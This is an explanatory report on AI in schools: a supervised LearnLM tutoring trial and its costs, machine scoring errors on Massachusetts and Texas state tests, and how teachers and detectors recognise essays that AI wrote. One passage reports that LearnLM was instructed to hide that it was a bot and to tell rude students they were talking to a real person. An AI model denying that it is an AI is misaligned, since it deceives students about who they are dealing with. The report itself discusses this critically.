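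The review after the trial found no harmful content and only five factual errors, about one in every 720 drafts. Three were mistakes about details of the chat, such as telling a student who had answered "impossible" that they had answered "certain". Another gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, and the last was a stray word in Chinese characters. The tutor who corrected the highest common factor changed a single digit in a fluent, friendly message, so at least some of the checking was careful.

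However, the count of five may be too low. The same group of tutors carried out the review, which covered the messages they had edited or rewritten. The LearnLM team describes no similar review of the 2,691 messages that tutors sent unchanged, and a mistake in one of those would not have been counted. Tutors had already corrected all five recorded errors, so the trial can't show what share of LearnLM's errors they caught.

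The true number of errors was probably still small. If the tutors had caught only half of them, there would have been ten, or fewer than 0.3% of the drafts. An expert could look for missed errors by rereading the approved messages, but a small sample would not be enough. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would rule out only error rates above about 1%. Rereading all 2,691 messages at ten seconds each would take less than eight hours.

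Finding no harmful content in 3,617 messages is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1,200, even if the review would have caught every case. A platform that sends a million messages a week would need much stronger evidence.

### Did the students learn more?

The researchers measured learning by whether students answered later questions correctly. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

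| Outcome | Hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM | LearnLM's advantage over tutor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% [63.8, 66.9] | 91.2% [88.5, 93.6] | 93.0% [90.4, 95.3] | +1.8 points [−1.7, +5.4] |
| Any later question on the topic right | 86.8% [85.7, 88.0] | 94.9% [92.6, 96.8] | 95.4% [93.1, 97.1] | +0.4 points [−2.5, +3.3] |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2% [54.2, 58.2] | 60.7% [55.8, 65.4] | 66.2% [61.1, 71.2] | +5.5 points [−1.4, +12.4] |

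Students clearly did better on the second try after either kind of chat than after the hints. Supervised LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over a tutor alone on the next topic attracted the most attention, but its interval includes zero. The LearnLM team puts the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The uncertainty may be somewhat larger, because about 700 answers came from at most 74 students, and the analysis adjusted for each student's earlier performance but apparently not for repeated answers by the same student. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds of chat worked about equally well.

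A qualified teacher was responsible for every message in both kinds of chat. Tutors reviewed every LearnLM draft before a student saw it, so the trial can't show how much their checking contributed. A reader who commented on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* argued that Google had really tested human tutoring with AI assistance. The reader also pointed out that LearnLM's messages were reviewed before being sent, but the tutors' own messages were not.

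Some of the edits may have reduced learning by cutting LearnLM's questions short. Bibi Groot, who co-led the trial for Eedi, suspects that LearnLM did well because it made students reason about their own mistakes, while tutors working alone tended to diagnose the problem and fix it quickly. But another question doesn't help a student who gives up in frustration, so the number of overrides doesn't show whether they were wise. The same was true when teachers moved students ahead in Cognitive Tutor.

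### What approving every message costs

The trial could not measure how long tutors spent checking messages, because they switched between supervising and tutoring within the same hour. Afterwards, the LearnLM team ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked as usual and six others played students. A new chat began every minute until the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or a student had waited more than a minute. The team combined the results with the length of the chats and a typical British rate for online tutors, £35.29 an hour.

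| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Chats per hour | 35 | 41 |
| Cost per chat | £1.00 | £0.86 |

A supervised chat took about 87 seconds of a tutor's time, compared with about 102 seconds for a chat the tutor wrote alone, a saving of only about a seventh. A typical chat had about eight turns, so the tutor had roughly 11 seconds per turn to read the student's reply, read the draft and fix it if necessary. The real saving may be even smaller, since the simulation counted how many chats tutors had open when they could no longer cope.

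The 74 students in the tutoring group had 971 chats with tutors over the seven weeks. As a rough estimate, a class of thirty chatting at the same rate would have about 56 chats in its weekly hour of mathematics. Supervising them would take almost an hour and 25 minutes of tutors' time and cost about £48 a week, or about £1,700 over 35 school weeks.

The class's own teacher could not approve every AI message during the lesson. With 56 chats of 5.1 minutes each, an average of nearly five would be open at any moment, and the tutors in the simulation, who had no class to manage, reached their limit at 3.5. A school that wants the protection the trial offered would have to pay for extra people to do this work.

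### The argument for dropping the check

Nearly all of that cost is the tutor's time. LearnLM's share of the 86 pence was less than half a penny, so without tutors the weekly lesson would cost about 20 pence instead of £48. If the checks were only meant to catch factual errors, each recorded error would have cost about £78 to catch.

Craig Barton of Eedi says he would be happy with five small mistakes in a thousand answers, a worse rate than LearnLM's, and that his own error rate in the classroom was considerably higher. Eedi plans to move from a "human-in-the-loop", who checks every message, to a "human-on-the-loop", who steps in when the system flags a chat that has gone off track. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", although tutors approved every AI message in the trial.

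No More Marking, a British assessment company, was impressed by the error rate but still thinks the errors matter. It calculates that a student who received 50 messages in every mathematics lesson would see about 12 errors a year. Students in the trial received far fewer, about 15 AI messages a week. At that rate, a student would see fewer than one error a year, and a class of thirty would see about 22 in total. No More Marking adds that when a teacher makes a mistake at the board, two or three puzzled students often speak up, but in a private chat the only person who can object is the student who already got the question wrong.

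Keeping tutors in place would not guarantee that they catch such errors. Bainbridge's warning about monitoring applies here, because at the trial's error rate a tutor working at full capacity would see an error only about every two hours. At least 12 of the 17 tutors corrected none of the five recorded errors. The tutors also became more comfortable with AI during the trial, and one reported being disappointed when a chat came without its suggestions. The LearnLM team doesn't report whether tutors approved more drafts over time, though this could be checked in the platform's logs.

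The tutors probably kept reading because one draft in four needed some other change. If a newer model stops overusing emojis and learns when to end a conversation, tutors will have less reason to read closely and may be more likely to miss a wrong digit.

A moderator who sees only flagged chats can't help until the system detects that something is wrong, and a polite message that gives the wrong highest common factor doesn't look like a chat that has gone off track.

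Counting only factual errors also leaves out most of what the tutors did, since 64% of their edits were to pacing or tone. Without the tutors, about one message in nine would have gone out at a pace that a tutor thought needed changing. Developers could probably fix some of this without a person, since LearnLM's instructions allowed it to "dig deeper" after a right answer, and the model behind it, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old. But another trial would have to test whether students would persist with such a tutor when nobody adjusts its messages.

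Without a tutor approving each message, it would also be false to tell students that they were speaking to a real person. LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot, and its instructions included a reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That was defensible while a tutor approved each message and students had been told that tutors might use AI.

A middle option is for tutors to approve every message in a random tenth of chats, which would reveal common faults with about a tenth of the work. Most errors would still reach students, so this suits a mathematics quiz better than a conversation in which a student might mention self-harm. The LearnLM team cautions that the results offer limited evidence for subjects such as history or literature, where fewer questions have a single right answer.

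### A larger trial, still with supervision

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in April 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involved 1,525 students in ten schools. Each student stayed in one group throughout, and the main outcome was an independent standardized test, so the trial should be a much better guide to lasting learning. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) sets out the four groups:

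- standard Eedi materials without a tutor;
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception;
- an AI tutor that also knows the student's past performance;
- a human tutor without AI.

A human tutor still reviewed every AI message in both AI groups. The trial may therefore show whether supervised AI is worth paying for, but it can't show whether the supervision itself is worth paying for without a fifth group that received unchecked AI messages. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, and Barton later expected them by September, but none seem to have appeared by early December.

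### When nobody approves the messages

Trials in which AI answers students directly give mixed results, and several found problems that checking each message would not solve. Eedi cites an experiment with about a thousand mathematics students at a Turkish high school, in which those who practised with GPT-4 did better while they had it but did worse on a later exam, taken without AI, than students who had practised without it. The chatbot had done some of the thinking for them. A human supervisor could have blocked the answers, but a developer can also instruct the AI to withhold them. *One Click Away* reports a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, for which the researchers had Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, configured to coach students rather than give answers.

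At the University of Maryland, researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses. Students with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in other sections of the same course, and their activity on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower, according to results quoted in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026). The researchers suggest that the tutor displaced other learning activities. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual classes could affect the result, and university students have more freedom to skip work than schoolchildren do. But if the explanation is right, a supervisor could have approved every message and missed the harm. An instructor who noticed that students had stopped opening the readings would have been more likely to catch it.

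A school study by the same lead researcher, Jing Liu, looked more promising. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how 6,000 middle school students in Arizona got access to Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The students were not randomly assigned, so the heavier users may have scored higher because they were more motivated. Teachers chose which problems to set and could upload their own, so they had some control over the tutor without having to read its chats.

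AI tutors may have bigger weaknesses than inaccuracy. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported in December that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) added that the AI tool in the study struggled to give high-quality feedback. Some students also hardly use AI tutors. K-12 Dive reported on a Stanford study of a reading tutor in two school districts, where students averaged about two and five minutes a week, compared with the 30 minutes the provider recommended. Adding a human tutor raised use by only one minute in one district and 4.4 minutes in the other.

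*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from the Stanford tutoring research group NSSA, concludes that current research supports using AI to help human tutors but not to replace them. One tool that helps tutors is Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford SCALE compares with LearnLM. It suggests three replies, which the tutor can choose from, edit or regenerate. In a trial with 1,000 elementary school students, those whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain reached nine points for students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors.

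The government plans to make AI tutoring tools available to schools in England by the end of 2027, possibly before there is better evidence. Schools Week's *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* reports that it is unclear how involved human teachers and tutors will be. Some relevant results could arrive before the end of 2027. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, researchers will compare Gemini's Guided Learning mode with ordinary homework support for Year 9 mathematics in up to 51 schools in spring and summer 2027. An in-class test will then measure what the students have learned.

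## Scoring errors in state tests in Massachusetts and Texas

In some states, a machine scores most essays on state tests, paid scorers read a share of them, and teachers see the results only weeks later. A teacher can still catch an error then, as one did in July 2025 at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts. The fault that caused the error affected about 1,400 essays across the state.

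### A zero that should have been a six

The test was the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System, or MCAS. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the teacher noticed in mid-July that some students' scores did not fit their essays, and the principal and district leaders soon heard about it. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored three of the essays. Two of the original scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

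The problem then reached the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), whose testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had people or machines rescore the affected essays. DESE said that by early August it had resolved the fault, which it called a technical issue. Families usually receive full score reports in the fall, so most probably never saw the wrong scores.

ClassCloud reports that the teacher taught third grade. In that grade, Massachusetts DESE awards up to four points for developing ideas and up to three for standard English, so a 0 means the essay earned no points on either, and a 6 is one point short of full marks. Two careful readers might differ by a point or two, which could explain the score differences on the other two essays, but they would be unlikely to differ by six.

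A scoring engine of this kind learns from essays that people have already scored. Massachusetts DESE (2019) told the state's education board that calibrating one takes thousands of sample answers for each question. The department had already tried an engine on students' answers to a 2017 essay question. In 2025, people also scored 10% of the essays to check the engine's scores.

That check should have had many chances to reveal the fault. If human scorers read a random tenth of the roughly 750,000 essays, they would have seen about 140 of the 1,400 that were scored wrongly. Yet the department says it learned of the problem during the period when districts could report discrepancies.

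One possible reason is that 140 disagreements in 75,000 essays would lower the overall rate of agreement by only about 0.2 percentage points, so anyone who looked only at that average could easily miss them. It is also possible that the fault did not affect the sampled essays, or that it arose after people had read them. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% of essays might be too few, but reading more would help little unless someone also followed up each large disagreement.

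### Why one report was enough

At the overall error rate, a class of 25 students who each wrote one essay would have about 0.05 incorrectly scored essays on average, so more than 95% of teachers would have had no errors to find.

The scoring errors were probably not spread evenly, since one teacher found three suspect scores. If they were, only about one class in 70,000 would have three faulty essays, and the state's 750,000 essays would fill only 30,000 classes of 25. The department said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but its own total works out at almost ten essays per district.

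The teachers together were very likely to find a scoring error, even though any one of them was unlikely to. Suppose they could see 700 of the wrongly scored essays, and each essay had a 1% chance of prompting a report. About 693 would go unreported, but the chance of at least one report would be 99.9%. One report was enough because the errors seem to have had a common cause, so Cognia could look for the rest. If the state had treated the Lowell report as an appeal about three students, it would have corrected only those three scores.

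For this to work, many teachers had to be able to compare the essays with their scores. Massachusetts DESE gave schools early access to the scores and to about half of the essays in grades 3–8 (Massachusetts DESE, 2025). Teachers could not check the other half this way. Schools could download released essays again the following year (Massachusetts DESE, 2026).

Teachers also needed a standard to compare the essays with. Massachusetts DESE's *2026 MCAS Sample Student Work and Scoring Guides* (2026) includes annotated essays at every score point, usually with at least two at the highest score to show that students can earn top marks in different ways. A teacher can use examples like these to defend a 6 to someone who doesn't know the student. Even a teacher reluctant to change an AI's mark, as many in the Greek experiment were, might report a 0 that was clearly wrong.

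Finally, the report had to arrive in time and reach someone who could order rescoring. Under a Massachusetts DESE schedule, apparently for the same summer, the formal reporting window runs for six days, from August 6 to 11, and the department will not review reports submitted later. Boston.com places the mid-July report within the discrepancy period, so schools could apparently raise problems earlier. If the teacher had first looked at the essays in September, the wrong scores would probably have gone into the official results.

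### How Texas divides the work

Texas sends more essays to people than Massachusetts does. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine scores every written answer in English on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). At least a quarter of these answers then go to trained human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's. People score all the written answers in Spanish.

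Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the system chooses which reading and language arts answers a person will score:

- It picks about 10% at random, to monitor both the engine and the human scorers.
- It sends answers with unusual features, such as vocabulary the engine did not meet in training.
- It sends answers on which the engine has low confidence, often because they fall on the border between two scores.

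The human scorers do not see the engine's score, so they cannot anchor on it. In spring 2024 they scored 28% of 9.7 million answers, and the remaining 7 million or so received only a machine score.

The engine's scores agreed poorly with human scores on the low-confidence answers, so its confidence was a useful guide to which answers people needed to score. But only the random tenth can reliably reveal mistakes in its high-confidence scores. The report found that the engine met all its performance criteria on that sample, though Cambium, which makes the engine, did the analysis.

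The agency told The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026) that it pauses scoring if an engine stops matching human scores closely enough, then reprograms the engine and rescores all affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, worries that over time "people stop checking."

### What Dallas's rescored tests show

Texas districts and parents can ask for a human to rescore a test. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025 and that scores rose on 35% of them. The table compares this with other groups of tests, including the statewide totals for 2026 from Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026).

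| Tests | Submitted for rescoring | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, all grades, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, third grade, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a district of about 900 students, 2025 | 79 | about 37% |
| Texas, reading, 2025 (part-way through the reviews) | about 21,600 | 28% |
| Texas, reading, 2026 | 64,489 | about 21% |

Districts choose which tests to submit, so these percentages are not error rates. Districts pay $50 for each test whose score does not change, which gives them a reason to pick essays that look underscored. If Dallas paid for every unchanged test, it spent about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose. The statewide percentage fell as requests tripled, as one would expect if districts had submitted their most promising cases first.

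The rules also count only the disagreements that raise a score, since rescoring can never lower one. Suppose two equally accurate scorers disagree on 40% of essays, and the second is as likely to give a lower score as a higher one. Rescoring would still raise 20% of the scores.

People rather than the engine had originally given 42% of the more than 13,300 reading scores that rose in 2026, although people score only about a quarter of the answers. This doesn't show that they are less accurate than the engine, because they get many of the hardest answers.

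In July 2025, a Texas court considered the Dallas argument and ruled against districts that had sued over the state's scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

The third-grade result in Dallas is harder to dismiss because nearly 40% of the rescored tests gained at least 4 points out of 10, and about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring across the state also gained points. The rubric may explain some of the large jumps. An essay that gets zero for its ideas also gets zero for its use of language, so raising the ideas score by one step can lift the total from 0 to as much as 6. The state could check for a wider problem in third grade by having experts rescore a random sample of third-grade essays without seeing the original scores.

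The agency's preferred figure is also a poor measure of the error rate. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of the open-ended answers on the reading tests. But most of the others were never rescored, so the figure leaves out any errors in their scores.

### Who asks for a second reading

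Appeals can change students' results and schools' ratings. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students who had failed English passed. One of them could then stay in an athletics period with the basketball team instead of taking a remedial class. After rescoring in Arlington, 38 campuses got higher scores, and some ratings rose by a whole letter grade.

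But many students depend on their district to appeal for them. Thomas Jefferson's principal, Ben Jones, said that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), just over 250 of the state's approximately 1,200 districts and charter networks submitted requests in 2026. One district reviewed its scores and decided that requests would not help its results or its campus ratings. That is a sensible use of public money, but an error that doesn't affect a rating may never get a second reading.

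Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in rescoring requests to superintendents telling each other about the process. Better access to students' answers may also have helped. Texas Education Agency (2025) announced that from spring 2026, districts could download the written answers of a whole campus or district. Districts still have to act quickly. ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI* explains that a higher score counts toward the school's rating only if the request came within the rescoring window. A higher score from a later request helps only the student.

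Texas has begun to rescore some essays without waiting for a request. A state law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* says the Texas Education Agency would start early. Texas Education Agency (2026) confirmed that, since the December 2025 tests, people have rescored these essays whenever a student was within one point of the next performance level. No one has to notice an error or risk the fee. However, the rule doesn't take into account how likely a score is to be wrong, so it could easily miss an essay that received a zero but should have received a six.

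The largest recent correction in Texas involved very short answers, such as a single word or number. The automated engine had not scored any of them. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit on the reading tests, roughly twice the number of scores that rose after rescoring requests that year. Content experts found these answers in an annual review of responses that did not fit the original scoring rules. They might, for example, give credit to a student who wrote "ferst" instead of "first". The agency reviewed more than 1.6 million tests itself, so students did not need their districts to appeal.

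The agency estimates that having people score every essay would cost Texas an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. That is about $5 or $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests in 2026.

### New Jersey keeps a quarter for people

New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026, with a machine scoring most of the writing. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* reports that Cambium, which runs the tests, expected about 25% of the answers to go to human scorers. As in Texas, the system flags unusual and borderline answers for them. This could mean more human scoring than before, since a machine alone had scored about 90% of essays on the previous year's tests.

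Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, wants a person to verify the writing of any student who fails. The state once had a stricter safeguard. Jeffrey Hauger, a former state director of assessments, said that from around 2016 a human and a machine both scored each piece of writing, and a second human read it if the two scores were far apart. Under that rule, an essay that got a 0 from the machine and a 6 from a person would have gone to a second human reader before any teacher saw the score.

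## Recognising work that students had AI write

The people who rescored essays in Massachusetts and Texas could compare them with a rubric and sample answers. A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote a student's essay has no such standard, because rubrics measure quality rather than authorship. The chatbot conversation that would settle the question is usually in the student's private account.

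### How well teachers tell the difference

In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) ran two early experiments in which each teacher read four essays in English on the same question. German and Swiss eleventh-graders had written two of the essays, and ChatGPT had written the other two, one deliberately weak and one strong.

In the first experiment, 89 trainee teachers were no better than chance at telling which essays AI had written. In the second, 200 experienced teachers recognised 73% of the students' essays but only 38% of ChatGPT's. The 73% overstates how well they could recognise students' work, because they attributed about two thirds of all the essays to students.

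The experienced teachers' mistakes depended on the quality of the essay. They recognised strong ChatGPT essays 65% of the time, but also attributed strong student essays to AI 37% of the time. They recognised weak ChatGPT essays only 11% of the time. A student could therefore avoid suspicion by asking ChatGPT for a weak essay, and an honest student who writes well might be wrongly suspected. However, every teacher judged the same two ChatGPT essays, so the rates could differ with other essays.

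The experienced teachers were about 80% sure of their answers on average but right only 55% of the time, and Fleckenstein and colleagues found no evidence that they were more confident when they were right. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes an experiment with pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT, in which confident teachers did no better than hesitant ones. Teachers did worse when the student's essay was particularly well written.

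Newer studies show little improvement. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published since the start of 2025 on whether people can recognize AI-generated text, images and voices. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly better than guessing. This standard was strict, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges and ignored how many texts each one read, so a study with 60 judges needed an accuracy of about 63% to meet it. University teachers did somewhat better in *DEDICAITE*, a randomized study with texts by students and GPT-4.

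| Who judged | What they read | AI texts recognized | Human texts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 trainee teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | School essays | 45% | 54% |
| 200 experienced teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | School essays | 38% | 73% |
| 60 trainee teachers (Ramos) | Essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 50% for both kinds combined | 50% for both kinds combined |
| 63 university lecturers (Ramos) | Academic excerpts in the style of German theses | 57% | 64% |
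| 295 university teachers (*DEDICAITE*) | Academic texts | 58% | 72% |

None of these studies tested the chatbots available to students at the end of 2026, which can probably imitate a student more convincingly.

Unlike in the experiments, teachers at school know how their students usually write, which helps them recognise AI-generated work. But nobody tells them that some of the essays are AI-generated, which makes it harder to detect. Researchers at the University of Reading used false student profiles to submit basic AI-generated work to markers who didn't know about the test. According to EdTech Chronicle's *Study*, 94% of it went undetected.

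### Does using chatbots help?

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested nine paid freelancers on 60 magazine and newspaper articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The five who often used chatbots to write or edit caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

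The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, which would count against a good student. The experienced readers knew which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse.

That knowledge can go out of date. One of the five readers caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% when Russell and colleagues switched to a newer model, o1-pro. The same reader caught none of the o1-pro articles written in a disguised style. The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, but having five readers check 150 student essays would cost $1,500 at the study's rate of $2 per reader per text.

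It is also unclear whether ordinary experience of using AI is enough to recognise its writing. In the UC San Diego experiment, teachers who had used ChatGPT still found the task hard. The five freelancers had worked closely with AI prose, whereas a teacher who uses a chatbot to make quizzes may never have read one of its essays. And the freelancers judged professional journalism, so their skill may not carry over to teenagers' essays.

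Instructions help less reliably. *DEDICAITE* found that advice on telltale features of language made no significant difference overall, though it raised accuracy from 59% to 75% among teachers outside the humanities. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) found that Czech speakers became more accurate, and better at judging their own accuracy, when they were told after each answer whether it was right. Teachers rarely get this feedback at school, because students have good reason not to tell a teacher who has accepted an AI-written essay as genuine.

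### How AI detectors work

In a CDT poll cited in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used an AI detector in the previous school year.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, divide detectors into three families:

- The simplest detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model. After "technology plays an important role in our", a model expects "lives". An essay that keeps choosing the expected word gets a high AI score.
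- "Zero-shot" detectors also start from a language model's predictions but use more elaborate measures, such as how predictable the text is to two different models.
- Classifiers learn from large collections of texts labelled as human or AI-written.

The detector then compares the score with a threshold. With a higher threshold, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI writing. Turnitin, a large supplier to schools, told Times Higher Education that it does not report scores below 20% and tests to keep false alarms under 1%, accepting that it will miss some AI text (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*).

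Scores from different AI detectors can mean different things. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that the software classifies as AI-written, while GPTZero's is the likelihood that AI was involved. A score of 40% from Turnitin suggests that AI wrote a substantial part of the essay, but the same score from GPTZero means that a human probably wrote it.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, can't show the teacher a source that the student copied. The teacher therefore can't check the detector's verdict against evidence. The detector gives a second opinion on the essay, but it doesn't show the teacher what the student did.

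### How often detectors accuse honest writers

The best commercial detectors rarely mistake ordinary human prose for AI writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI imitations of them. Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the human passages in every genre, and GPTZero and OriginalityAI fewer than 3%. RoBERTa, a free detector, wrongly flagged at least 30%. The three commercial detectors missed at most 7% of the AI passages in any genre.

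These conditions favoured the detectors. Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold separately for each genre to suit the test passages, which a teacher can't do. The passages came from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés, not student essays. Students can also edit what AI gives them, and *Trusting AI to detect AI* reports that mixing human and AI editing let up to 88% of AI-generated content escape detection.

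AI detectors may wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, a test for people learning English, but almost none by American eighth-graders. Learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) repeats these results and adds that the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had improved the word choice, so a learner who used AI to polish an essay was less likely to be flagged than one who wrote without help.

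Turnitin replied that, in its own analysis, its detector showed a significant difference only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Many school assignments are shorter than that.

Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT came into wide use. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. Professional editors had revised each manuscript, and their changes lowered one detector's rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%. So these detectors react to style as well as authorship, and they differ in which styles they classify as human. The study didn't include native writers, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from writing in a second language.

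Neither study measured how often commercial detectors wrongly flag school essays by students who are still learning English, which many schools need to know. Schools can't work this out from a supplier's average false-positive rate, because a detector with a 1% rate across all students could have a much higher rate for a small group.

### What a flag means when few students cheat

Even when a detector has a low false-alarm rate, a much larger share of its flags can be wrong. Suppose a teacher collects 150 essays, 30 of them written by AI. If the detector flags 80% of the AI-written essays (24) and 2% of the 120 student-written ones (2.4 on average), about one flag in eleven is wrong.

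Now suppose that only three essays are AI-written. The detector catches two or three of them and wrongly flags about three of the 147 student-written ones, so more than half of its flags are false. Its error rates are the same as before, but there are far fewer AI-written essays to catch and slightly more student-written ones to flag by mistake.

The table also shows what would happen if the teacher used no detector and judged as accurately as the experienced teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment.

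| Who checks the 150 essays | AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 30 | 24 | 2.4 | 9% |
| Detector | 3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 55% |
| Experienced teacher | 30 | 11.3 | 32.4 | 74% |
| Experienced teacher | 3 | 1.1 | 39.7 | 97% |

Teachers would probably accuse fewer students than this in their own classrooms, since those in the experiment knew some of the essays were AI-written. But the comparison suggests a teacher's hunch is usually weaker evidence than a flag from a good detector.

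Teachers rarely know how many of their students' essays are AI-written. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* reports that 12% of British undergraduates put AI-generated text straight into their submissions in 2026, up from 3% in 2024. Small's *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (2026) covers a Pew survey in which 10% of American teenagers used chatbots for most or all of their schoolwork. If 12% of the 150 essays were AI-written, about one in six flags would be false.

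The risk to an honest student also grows with every assignment. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a student who hands in 20 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes an autistic student in the UK whose work the same software flagged twice. The university cleared the student both times.

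### A grade lowered over a 31% score

Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a Maryland high school, wrote an assignment in September 2025 that included a description of the music she listens to. Her teacher sent her a screenshot from a detector that put the probability of AI use at 30.76%. Taken at face value, that score meant she had probably not used AI.

Ostovitz wrote back through the school's online platform that the work was hers and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher did not reply and lowered Ostovitz's grade. When her mother met the teacher in mid-November, the teacher said they had never seen the message. Her mother told NPR that after the meeting, the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

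The district said it advises teachers not to rely on detectors and had not paid for this one. Ostovitz waited about two months for a conversation that might have settled the matter in September. She now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

A dispute can last much longer when an institution defends the accusation. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, got a zero in 2024 for an essay that Turnitin had scored as 100% AI-generated. Newby, who was in a programme for students with autism and related disorders, had written it with help from the programme's tutors. He submitted results from two other detectors that classed the essay as human-written. The university still found him responsible, and the official who made that decision also rejected his appeal.

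In January 2026, a judge called the university's decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to clear the student's record, Newsday reported. According to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026), the professor had believed that the academic integrity office would evaluate the case independently. The official who rejected the appeal relied instead on a faculty group's view that the professor's evidence was good enough. The second layer of review therefore added little protection.

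A false flag can also do harm without a formal accusation. In an experiment by Du, Liu and Xian, a made-up detection report lowered a paper's marks.

### Watching the work instead

Teachers can look at how a student produced an essay rather than guess from the finished text. John Grady, an English teacher near Cleveland, runs every essay through the AI detector GPTZero. When the score is above 50%, he checks the document's revision history for how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made. If both look low, he asks the student to explain. He told NPR that students who used AI admit it about 75% of the time, and then have to rewrite the essay for less credit.

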